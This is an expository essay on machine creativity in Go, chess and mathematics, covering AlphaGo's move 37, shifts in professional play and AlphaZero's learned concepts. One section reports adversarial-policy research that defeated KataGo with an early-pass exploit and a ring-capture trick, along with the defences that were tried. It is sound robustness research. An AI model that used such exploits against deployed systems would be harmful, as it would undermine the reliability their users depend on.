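# Whether machine discoveries in games and mathematics amount to new conceptual frames

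## What would count as a new frame

Computers have long helped with games and mathematics, mostly by calculating faster than people can. Since 2016 they have also surprised specialists with a Go move that professionals would not have considered (move 37 of a match that year), chess ideas that grandmasters could learn, record-breaking combinatorial constructions and, in 2026, proofs of famous conjectures. Commentators sometimes describe such a find as a surprising discovery and sometimes as a new way of thinking about the subject. A machine that works entirely within a problem people set up for it can find something nobody expected, but it has not changed the way of thinking about the subject.

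Whether any machine has gone further depends on what "further" means, and the usual terms for it (concept, paradigm, framework) overlap heavily. *Frame* here means only the objects, permitted steps and standard of success with which someone poses a problem. In school algebra, the objects are polynomial equations such as x² − 4x + 1 = 0, the permitted steps are the four operations of arithmetic and taking roots, and success is a formula that gives the solutions from the coefficients. People worked within this frame for a long time. The Babylonians essentially had the formula for degree two, as Fiona Brunk recounts in *The development of Galois theory*, and Italian mathematicians of the Renaissance solved degrees three and four.

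### Results, concepts and frames

A *new result* is a better move, construction or proof that people can state in the vocabulary they already have. One example is the Monster group. A group is a collection of symmetries that obeys four short axioms, one of which is that performing two of the symmetries in turn always gives another in the collection. Mathematicians spent 150 years listing the finite groups that do not break down into smaller ones. This work culminated in the Monster, which has more symmetries than the Earth has atoms and fits no pattern of other groups, yet mathematicians did not have to change any axiom to include it. In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy treats the whole list as a triumph of pushing limits while keeping strictly to the rules.

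A *new concept* is a reusable unit of knowledge, one that helps with problems other than the one it came from. Take the corners of a cube, subtract the edges and add the faces: 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, and so does every other convex solid with flat faces. Leonhard Euler put this forward in the eighteenth century without managing a rigorous proof. As a statement about solids it is a result. The quantity V − E + F, now the "Euler characteristic", is a concept, because it goes on working elsewhere. Suppose someone asks how many regular solids there can be. Let each face have p sides and let q faces meet at each corner. Every edge borders two faces and joins two corners, so pF = 2E = qV, and substituting this into V − E + F = 2 leaves

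1/p + 1/q = 1/2 + 1/E.

Since p and q are both at least 3, only five pairs fit, and they give the five Platonic solids. The same quantity stays constant when a surface bends or stretches. It is 0 for the surface of a ring doughnut and 2 for a sphere, so neither can be bent or stretched into the other.

A *new frame* is a change in the objects, steps or standard of success that alters which questions people can ask. The example from algebra begins with the search for a general formula that solves equations of degree five in radicals. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists. (Paolo Ruffini had published a proof with gaps in 1799.) Abel's theorem is important, but it does not change the frame, because it answers the old question. Some equations of degree five can still be solved in radicals, and algebraists wanted a criterion for telling which.

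Évariste Galois, who died in 1832, attached a new object to each equation, a group of permutations of its solutions. By the definition that Brunk quotes, an expression in the solutions is "rationally known" (in the examples below, equal to a rational number) exactly when every permutation in the group leaves its value unchanged. The solutions of x² − 4x + 1 = 0 are A = 2 + √3 and B = 2 − √3. Their sum is 4 and their product is 1, and both stay the same if A and B are swapped, so the group consists of the swap and the permutation that changes nothing. The solutions of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 are A = 2 and B = 1. Here A − B equals the rational number 1, but the swap would change it to −1, so the group contains only the permutation that changes nothing.

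An equation can be solved using roots exactly when its group can be broken down into cyclic groups. For the general equation of degree five, the group consists of all 120 rearrangements of the solutions, and it contains a group of 60 that is not cyclic and cannot be broken down. This explains why the search for a formula had failed. Algebraists could now study groups instead of equations, break groups down instead of rearranging formulas, and count an explanation of structure as success. They could also ask which finite groups cannot be broken down, a question nobody could have stated in terms of formulas for solutions. The Monster is one of those groups.

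Galois's contemporaries did not see it this way. Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre-François Lacroix refereed his memoir for the French Academy of Sciences in 1831, and they complained in their report, which the historian Ehrhardt (2021) quotes, that the memoir lacked the condition of solvability its title promised. The complaint had some merit by the old standard because, as Brunk notes, Galois's procedure for testing an equation worked only for someone who already knew the solutions. Joseph Liouville published the papers in 1846 but, according to MacTutor's *The development of group theory*, did not see that their importance lay in the group concept. Arthur Cayley defined groups abstractly in 1854, but this had little effect until he returned to the subject in 1878. Camille Jordan showed in papers from 1865 onwards that he understood what groups of permutations were for. Credit is also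 hard to assign, since Ruffini was already using groups of permutations in 1799. A new frame can fail the old frame's test and take decades to be recognised, so a verdict on a machine's discovery after only a few months, whether favourable or not, deserves some caution.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of the debate about machine creativity borrows its vocabulary from the British philosopher Margaret Boden (1936–2025). In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden says a creative idea or object must be new, surprising, and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history. Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity by the way each surprises people.

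*Combinational creativity* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The surprise is like that of seeing a 100-to-1 outsider win a race.

The other two kinds need the notion of a *conceptual space*, which Boden defines as any disciplined way of thinking that a certain social group knows and values. Examples include a theory in chemistry and the sonnet. People pick these spaces up from their culture, and the rules are largely implicit. *Exploratory creativity* finds something new inside an existing space. Boden compares it to a driver leaving the motorway to see what lies round a corner and finding a village that was already on the map. Some spaces, like noughts and crosses, have been exhausted, while others, like chess, are astronomically large. Exploration is not a lesser form of creativity, and du Sautoy reports Boden's view that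 it accounts for 97 percent of human creativity.

*Transformational creativity* changes the space itself, making ideas possible that were not possible before. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and aromatic chemistry followed. The Marginalian's *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition* (2026) quotes Boden as saying that the rules that generate familiar ideas can also generate a merely novel one, but not a radically original one.

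A frame is smaller than a conceptual space and much easier to inspect. A conceptual space consists of a community's habits, which even its members may struggle to describe. A programmer preparing a problem for a machine usually has to write the frame's objects, steps and standard of success in code, where anyone can read them.

The line between exploring and transforming is less clear than the labels suggest. Boden concedes that any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. She recommends counting superficial tweaks as exploration, but someone then has to judge which tweaks are superficial. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) tries to make that judgement less personal. It represents a science as a graph of rules connected by their logical dependencies, and proves that changes to the axioms, on which the other rules depend, have the most transformative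 potential. This seems right for Kekulé, but the method needs someone to draw the graph first, and people in an active field disagree about which rules depend on which.

### Search

A search needs a set of candidates, a way to propose them, and an *evaluator*, which is a program or rule that scores a candidate without human judgement. When someone tries every code on a four-digit padlock, the candidates are the 10,000 codes, counting upwards proposes them, and the evaluator is whether the lock opens. Most interesting problems have far too many candidates to try one by one, so the skill lies in proposing good ones. Some problems have no evaluator. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program, which Boden describes, bred images twelve at a time, and a person had to pick the parents of the next generation because Sims did not know which visual properties to favour.

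Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, restated Boden's theory in terms of search, with three sets of rules. R defines what belongs to the space, T is the strategy for moving through it, and E assigns value to what is found. Separating R from T is useful because two people can share the same rules but differ in technique, as an expert organist and a beginner do with Bach's chorale harmony, and because a given T may be unable to reach a candidate that satisfies R. So a machine with a much better T than any person has could astonish experts for years without changing R or E. Wiggins adds that a discovery made this way may matter more than many changes of rule, since a change of rule may admit only a single, dull new item.

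What happens to E matters just as much. Kekulé changed R and left E alone: chemists judged the ring as they had judged the chains, by whether it explained the chemical data. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, has the same restriction built in. The model first proposes altered rules and then looks for solutions under them, while the fixed requirements of the task stay as they were. Galois is the harder case, because his referees applied the existing E and were unimpressed. Wiggins suggests that a transformation would normally need to have value under the criteria of the original space, and leaves open how new ideas might change the criteria themselves. By that test Poisson and Lacroix were arguably right. A machine that works under an evaluator which people wrote and locked could, in principle, do what Kekulé did. It is much harder to see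 how it could do what Galois did. (Wiggins also treats transformation as search one level up, among sets of rules, which invites the objection that every discovery is search in some space.)

### Units for describing neural networks

The distinction has a practical use in interpretability research, which tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining its internals. A network converts its input into long lists of numbers called activations, then transforms them layer by layer using weights, which are numbers set during training. Reading weights one at a time explains almost nothing, so researchers need larger units to describe the computation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. For example, one direction might be strongly active when the text is in French. A *circuit* is a set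 of features or individual neurons, and the connections through which they carry out a recognisable piece of the computation. For example, a circuit might detect that a word has occurred before and raise the probability of whatever followed it last time.

People chose these units of analysis, and they may have chosen badly. If a description in terms of features leaves much of a network's behaviour unexplained, researchers can look for more features or for a better kind of part. AI research agents, programs that plan and run experiments with little supervision, could speed up the search for more features, which would be search inside a frame. Some people hope the agents will also find the better kind of part. Games and mathematics are sensible places to check whether machines have done anything similar before, because researchers can usually identify what people fixed in advance and test what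 the machines produced.

### Four questions for every case

There is no accepted test for a change of frame. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes testing for transformational creativity as an open and potentially unsolvable problem, and offers signs to watch for, such as an agent that derives a novel non-Euclidean geometry. Signs that large would leave most actual cases unsorted. Four plainer questions do better:

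1. What had people fixed before the machine started?
2. What could the machine change?
3. What did it return?
4. Who turned the find into a concept and named it?

BACON, a family of programs under development since the mid-1970s, is a useful test case. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues gave the programs experimental data from historical scientists' notebooks, and the programs rediscovered Ohm's law, Kepler's third law and several others. As Boden explains, people had chosen the data, assumed that there was a mathematical relationship to find, and told the programs to try a constant or a straight line before a ratio or a product, leaving the programs to vary the formula. Boden classes the programs as exploratory because the original breakthrough was to ask whether mathematics could describe such events at all. It is harder to classify the programs' addition of 273 to the Celsius temperature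 in an equation, which Boden counts as reinventing the Kelvin scale. But a constant in an equation is a result, and only someone who knows what absolute temperature is useful for would see a concept in it.

People do not always know what they have fixed. In a case that Boden also describes, researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary program to breed oscillator circuits in real hardware and got a primitive radio receiver, which was picking up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. The outcome depended on printed circuit boards acting as aerials, and even on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. The program could use far more than its makers had intended, but they had still set the goal of an oscillating circuit, and they recognised the radio when they investigated afterwards.

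## AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, it is much easier to see what people had fixed than it was with the oscillator that turned into a radio. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives some extra points for moving second. The stones and the grid are the objects of the frame, the legal moves are its steps, and winning is its standard of success.

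AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, worked entirely inside that frame. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game has become the stock example of machine creativity.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical position in Go offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain how AlphaGo could choose its moves after examining only a tiny fraction of them. They describe the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee was stronger but combined the same parts.

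The first part is a *policy network*, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move. The researchers trained it to imitate people using 28.4 million positions from games on the KGS internet server between players the server ranked 6 to 9 dan, a rank that does not make them professionals. On positions held back from training, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57.0 percent of the time, against 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. AlphaGo itself used a smaller, faster version that reached 55.4 percent. The researchers then had a copy of the network play about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its weights to make it win more often. This copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

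The second part is a *value network*, which takes a position and estimates who will win as a single number. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game. When they had earlier used many positions from the same human games, the network memorised how those games ended and did badly on new ones.

The networks received each position as 48 planes, which are 19 × 19 grids of zeros and ones that each record one property of every point. Three planes gave the colour of the stone, if any. Others gave the number of liberties, how many turns ago a stone was played, and how many stones a move would capture. Silver and colleagues say these features come directly from the rules, apart from one tactical feature, which computed the outcome of *ladders*. In a ladder, one player chases a group that is always a move from capture, often diagonally across the whole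 board. Another plane marked moves that were legal and did not fill the player's own eyes (small enclosed spaces that keep a group safe), which is also advice about good play more than a rule. With only the first four planes, a network of the same size predicted 47.6 percent of human moves instead of 55.4, and AlphaGo using that network won 15 percent of its games against the standard version.

The third part is *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that chooses a move by simulating many continuations and favouring those that turn out well or are little explored. The program builds a tree in which the nodes are positions and the branches are moves. For each move *a* from a position *s*, it stores the prior probability P from the policy network, the number N of simulations that have gone through the move, and the average evaluation Q of the positions they reached. Every simulation starts from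 the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N(s) counts all the simulations that have chosen a move from s, and c = 5. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It starts high for moves that the policy network favours, shrinks as a move collects visits, and slowly grows for an unvisited move while the simulations go elsewhere.

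When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network estimates its value, and a much faster, cruder policy plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results and updates Q and N for every move along the path. When the search ends, it plays the move with the most visits. A high average over a few visits may be a fluke, but a move usually gets many visits only if it keeps doing well.

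The prior P came from the network trained to imitate human moves, even though the copy trained further by self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo's search therefore began with the moves people were likely to play, and much of its evaluation of the resulting positions came from self-play.

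### Move 37

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. A stone on the third line is good for securing territory along the side, and one on the fourth for influence over the centre. A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. The target is usually on the third line, so the shoulder hit usually lands on the fourth. With move 37, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line, above a white stone on the fourth. According to the theory of the time, this let White take too much territory on the side in return for influence of doubtful worth.

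The professional commentating on the game put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming there had been a mistake. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes before answering. David Silver, who led the project, says in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised AlphaGo's makers too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the chance of a person playing it as 1 in 10,000, an estimate from the network that had learned to imitate people.

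This example uses invented numbers to show how the search can get past such a low estimate. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The favourite has a prior of 0.5 and an average evaluation of 0.10, and nearly all the simulations so far have gone through it. The unusual move has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits, so its Q is 0.

- After 10,000 simulations, the favourite scores 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 and the unusual move scores 0.05. The search keeps passing it over.
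- After 50,000, the favourite's bonus has shrunk to about 0.011 and the unusual move's has grown to about 0.112. That is just enough to earn it a visit.
- If the evaluation comes back as −0.2, the move drops out again for a long time. If it comes back as 0.2, the move scores about 0.256, far above the favourite, and it goes on attracting visits for as long as its average stays higher.

AlphaGo could play out about 1,000 games a second on each processor thread, so it could easily reach numbers of this size. But AlphaGo plays the most visited move, and the new move starts 50,000 visits behind. To address this, the match version extended the search when the most visited move differed from the move with the highest average.

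The exploration bonus only gets an unlikely move examined. Whether the search keeps favoring the move depends on its evaluation, half of which came from a network trained on the program's own games. A program that starts from human habits can therefore depart from them without anyone specifying which habits are wrong.

Google DeepMind also says that the move upended centuries of traditional wisdom, which seems too strong. Later and stronger programs rate move 37 as very good, but they rate several other moves about as highly, and by their evaluation it barely shifted the balance of the game. Lee's reply was sound. A recent network for KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search. This suggests that move 37 depended less on deep calculation than on judging how a certain shape would turn out much later in the game. Humans also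 find such moves. Google DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for move 78 of game four, which Lee played and which helped him win his only game of the match.

After seeing move 37, Lee said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." That is hard to dispute if creative means new, surprising and valuable, as Boden defines it. But taken alone, move 37 is a new result rather than a new conceptual frame. Players already had the term "shoulder hit" and could explain that this one was odd because it was a line too high.

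### Moves that players could reuse

Other novelties from AlphaGo proved useful in many games. The Cambridge philosopher Marta Halina describes several in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), and each contradicted something players had been teaching one another.

AlphaGo and its successors played the *three-three invasion* in the opening. This is a stone on the point three lines in from both edges of a corner, underneath an opponent's stone on the fourth lines. Players had long known the invasion but usually saved it for later, because it gives the opponent a wall of stones facing the centre. AlphaGo also played the "giant crawl", a long row of stones along the second line. A proverb calls the second line the route to defeat, since each stone there secures very little territory while the opponent builds a wall above. Players also intensely study *joseki*, standard corner sequences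 they regard as balanced for both sides. AlphaGo regularly played elsewhere one or more moves before professionals thought a joseki was over, which suggests that some of what players believed about these exchanges was mistaken.

Strategies such as the early three-three invasion come much closer to new concepts than move 37 does, because a player who understands them can use them in many other games. But AlphaGo produced only moves. People noticed what the moves had in common, gave the giant crawl its name, and argued about why it worked. Fan Hui, who had begun working with DeepMind after losing to the program, wrote a commentary on AlphaGo's innovations with Lucas Baker, a software engineer there. Halina notes that players were still debating how such strategies contributed to the program's strength.

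AlphaGo had started from human games, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program could become stronger without them. The program, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from playing itself. It had one network instead of AlphaGo's two, and used tree search during training as well as in play. The network began with random weights, so the program's first games were close to random, and it learned from their results. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee.

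Human examples had evidently held the program back, at least in the long run, but people still supplied its frame. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college in Indiana, list what AlphaGo Zero received: the legal moves in each position, a scoring rule, and a limit of 722 moves per game. Its input had 17 planes, down from AlphaGo's 48. They recorded the stones over recent turns and whose turn it was, but nothing about ladders. The program developed play that people could describe in terms of shape, influence and territory. It mastered ladders only late in its training, although they are one of the first things a human beginner learns. So it reached much of the same knowledge as human players by a different route, while its standard of success stayed the same.

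### Whose conceptual space?

Halina mainly asks whether AlphaGo solves problems with anything like the insight that psychologists look for in animals. One sign of insight is working out a solution before acting. In one experiment, a raven faced food hanging from a perch on a string too long to lift in one pull. After a few pecks at the string, the raven pulled up a length, held the slack underfoot, and repeated this without error until it had the food. Halina thinks tree search gives AlphaGo a comparable ability, because the program simulates moves before choosing one.

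Insight also seems to require a general understanding of how things work. An animal that knows that wire bends and hooks catch can apply this to a new problem. (Such tests are hard to interpret. A crow named Betty became famous for bending a wire into a hook, but biologists later found that wild crows of the same species make hooked tools.) AlphaGo has no understanding of this kind. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. People can adjust to this immediately, but AlphaGo cannot, because its networks learned to estimate the winner under one set of rules on one size of board. Silver drew the same contrast in his interview with MIT Technology Review, saying that a person would not need another 2,000 years to learn a game whose rules had changed.

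Halina says there is a compelling case that AlphaGo is responsible for transformational creativity, not just exploration. Professional Go was a conceptual space in Boden's sense, with habits of thought that its community shared and valued. Players had studied the game for some 3,000 years, and Halina cites DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that professionals thought they were approaching perfect play. After AlphaGo, they had to reconsider much of what they taught.

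According to You On AI Field Guide's *Move 37*, Marcus du Sautoy agrees that the move was new, surprising and valuable, and that no programmer came up with it, but he calls it exploratory because AlphaGo did not change the rules of Go.

These verdicts are about different spaces. Du Sautoy means everything the rules permit, which included move 37 long before anyone played it. Halina means the way professionals thought about the game, in which a shoulder hit on the fifth line at that moment was close to unthinkable. Someone could consistently accept both views, but there would still be disagreement over which space should count when judging whether a machine has done something transformational.

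Du Sautoy's own examples give Halina some support. In *The types of creativity*, he illustrates transformation with Picasso's cubism and Schoenberg's atonality. Schoenberg changed what composers regarded as music, not what sounds an orchestra could make. A proverb such as "the second line is the route to defeat" seems rather like the conventions of tonality, which experts follow because they have served them well. If abandoning tonality was a transformation, abandoning the proverb might be a small one.

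Unlike Schoenberg's listeners, who had to learn a new way of judging a piece, Go players accepted the giant crawl because it won under the rules they had always used. Wiggins separates the rules of a space from the strategy for moving through it, and the proverbs belong with the strategy because they were advice about where to look. AlphaGo therefore made a large correction to human strategy inside an unchanged frame. This is roughly du Sautoy's view, though "exploratory" understates how much the professionals had to unlearn.

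It is also unclear that AlphaGo did the transforming. The program had never followed the proverb as a rule, so it had no rule to abandon. Its policy network gave some moves low probabilities because people seldom played them, and its evaluations overrode those probabilities. The people who had believed the proverb were the ones who changed their minds. Halina says that players' concepts and proverbs may have made them rigid, and describes AlphaGo as a powerful tool for overcoming this rigidity. That claim is more modest than saying the program transformed the players' space, and it is easier to defend.

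### How professional play changed

If AlphaGo changed how a community thinks, its effects should show up in the games that people play against each other. Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for them in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had a superhuman Go program estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's own choice, which took 58 billion simulated game patterns. They rated a decision more highly the less the player's move reduced the chance of winning compared with the program's choice. They also scored novelty by how early in a game a player's move departed from all earlier games in the records.

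According to Scientific American's account of the study, decision quality stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Novelty rose sharply at the same time. Professionals' new moves, which had been worse on average than familiar ones before AlphaGo, became associated with better decisions.

The timing makes it very likely that Go programs were the cause. It is harder to establish what the players learned, because the study rates moves using the same kind of program that professionals now train with. A player who memorises an opening that the program rates highly will score well even without understanding it. Other researchers have found professionals converging on fewer patterns since AlphaGo. This can be consistent with rising novelty, because if everyone adopts the same new openings, their games will differ from past games but resemble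 one another.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the separate fights on a board depend on one another, which would be harder to memorise. They repeatedly added a stone at random and used KataGo's estimates of who will end up owning each point to see which groups and contested areas shifted together. From these shifts they built a network of dependencies and took the largest eigenvalue of its matrix as the "tension" of the position. A player can settle each fight separately when tension is low, but one move may affect several groups at once when it is high.

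Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, peaking in 2016–2019 and then holding steady above its earlier level. Simpler habits, such as playing far from the previous move, do not explain the rise. Modern professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones. They seem to have learned to leave more of the board unresolved for longer, which would be a real change in how they think about the game. They have not fully mastered this, since their error rate still climbs through the late middlegame as fights accumulate.

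Higher tension does not in itself mean better play. Random moves produce more of it than professionals' moves do, and among human players it falls as they improve from novice to master. The timing is a bigger problem for crediting AlphaGo, because the rise began after 2008, about eight years too early. Cerioli and colleagues note that this coincides with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, but professionals probably didn't learn much from those. Even the 2015 version of Crazy Stone ranked only 6 dan on the KGS server, and AlphaGo beat it in 77 percent of games after giving it a four-stone head start. Something else was probably already changing professional Go, and AlphaGo accelerated the change.

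### Rings of stones

In Go, a group of stones that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is *alive* because the opponent cannot fill both at once and so can never capture it. A group without two eyes may die. Games between professionals depend largely on which groups are safe. Any program that beats professionals distinguishes living groups from dead ones in nearly every game, so it would be reasonable to infer that it has the concept of a living group.

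Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) gave good reason to doubt this inference in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. It had no access to KataGo's weights.

Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

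With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to this adversary. More simulations reduced the losses to 82 percent with a million per move and 72 percent with ten million, though the researchers played only 50 games at each of those settings. The adversary was a weak Go player that lost to human amateurs.

In a theory discussed in the comments under *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that the network may have learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group's stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. For example, each stone might pass a running total to its neighbours. This would count each liberty or eye once in a branching group, but in a ring the total could travel all the way round and be added to itself. A group with one eye would then score as if it had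 several and appear to need no defence. A discussion under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* mentions a possibly related problem that people had found earlier in another program, Leela Zero, which in some positions failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture.

A counting rule of this kind would give the right answer for almost every group that arises in ordinary play, so a program using it would have the same record against professionals as one using the correct rule. Strong play therefore cannot show which rule a program has, and so cannot show that it has the concept.

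People still make mistakes about things they understand. Professionals misread groups, and nobody says that they lack the concept of a living group. KataGo's misreading of the ring may be a similar error, like an optical illusion. The best test is what happens after correction. A person who has lost to the ring attack once, or heard it described, can recognise a bigger or differently shaped ring the next time.

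From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games (0.08 percent at first) began from positions in which the attack was already under way. KataGo became nearly immune to the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against the retrained network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained a new attacker against each defended program.

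| Defence | Games the new attacker won | Simulations per move for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four of these attackers used rings, which differed in size or contents in ways that hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. The transformer's failure also counts against the idea that convolution is to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents with the same weakness never meets one that exploits it. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs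 still struggle with.

Another of their attacks shows the same weakness with a different rule. Most versions of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule makes illegal. Yet an attacker won 91 percent of games (at 512 simulations per move) by setting up an exchange in which KataGo gave away two stones and the rule then barred it from recapturing. In ordinary games the rule almost never affects which move is best, so the network could play almost as well without using that input.

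"Fail to represent" may still be slightly too strong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was closed in one and had a gap in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those same channels. So part of the network responds to whether the ring is closed. This may be a representation of rings that the network uses badly, or only the place where the miscount shows up, and comparing activations cannot settle which. More search also helps, but that is weak evidence of understanding, because a simulation that runs far enough reaches the actual capture, where the rules determine the result.

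None of this means that KataGo has no concepts. Someone who thinks that whales are fish still has a concept of fish, and it serves them well at the fishmonger's. KataGo's way of assessing groups works in an enormous variety of positions, which is more than most human concepts can claim, and its boundary rarely shows in ordinary play. Wu had already seen other programs struggle with ring-shaped groups, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although many professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019. The same caution applies to move 37. Commentators found reasons for the move in terms of influence and the whole board, and the reasons may well be right, but the move would have looked exactly the same if AlphaGo's evaluation had rested on something else that happened to agree with them in that position. (Nobody outside DeepMind could test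 AlphaGo for blind spots, though Wang and colleagues note that another team's adversary beat a copy of its successor AlphaZero in 65 percent of games at 800 simulations per move.)

The clearest case of a transferable concept in these experiments comes from a person, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team. He studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and even won after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 simulations per move, and other players used the attack against several more programs. The adversary that had discovered the trick won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero. This comparison is a little unfair, because the adversary's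 search was built to predict KataGo's replies and so kept mispredicting Leela Zero's. Pelrine knew that the trick was to get the opponent to make a ring, and could look for a chance to do that against any program.

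## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters

We can infer little about a program's concepts from its moves, as KataGo's trouble with rings shows. Another approach is to look for concepts inside the network and then test whether people can learn them.

Researchers at DeepMind have looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. They gave it the rules of chess and the goal of winning, but no human games. Chess is a good place to look for new concepts because players have written down so many of the old ones. These include *material*, the total worth of a side's pieces; *mobility*, how freely they can move; and *king safety*, how well the king is protected from attack. Programmers had already turned many such ideas into formulas for conventional chess programs, or engines.

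### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether AlphaZero had learned anything that a chess player would recognise. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, the "bishop pair" function gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They took some functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and wrote 116 more themselves.

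The researchers looked for each concept with a *linear probe*, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the network. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, and tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. A successful probe shows that the layer holds the information in an easily readable form. But the board alone determines whether a player has the bishop pair, so a probe might succeed even if AlphaZero had learned nothing. To see what training had added, they ran the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network with random weights.

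AlphaZero trained for a million steps. For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. In the trained network, their accuracy typically rose through the first 10 or so of the 20 main layers and then levelled off. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. By step 128,000, the formula's piece values had come close to those beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns and a queen nine.

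Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He noticed skills appearing in much the same order. The version from step 16,000 lost because it misjudged material, the version from step 32,000 evaluated it well, and later versions were better at judging which attacks on a king would succeed.

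The human concepts found in AlphaZero may reflect the structure of chess, not just how people think about it. The forum post *asot natural abstractions and alphazero* connects the result with the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at similar high-level concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. But a probe for human concepts cannot detect any other concepts AlphaZero might use. When McGrath and colleagues broke AlphaZero's activations down into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

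A probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Stockfish has an "imbalance" score, which adjusts for how well particular combinations of pieces work together. The probes could predict this score from AlphaZero's early layers but no longer could by the last of the main layers, and the score contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation.

### Finding a concept without a label

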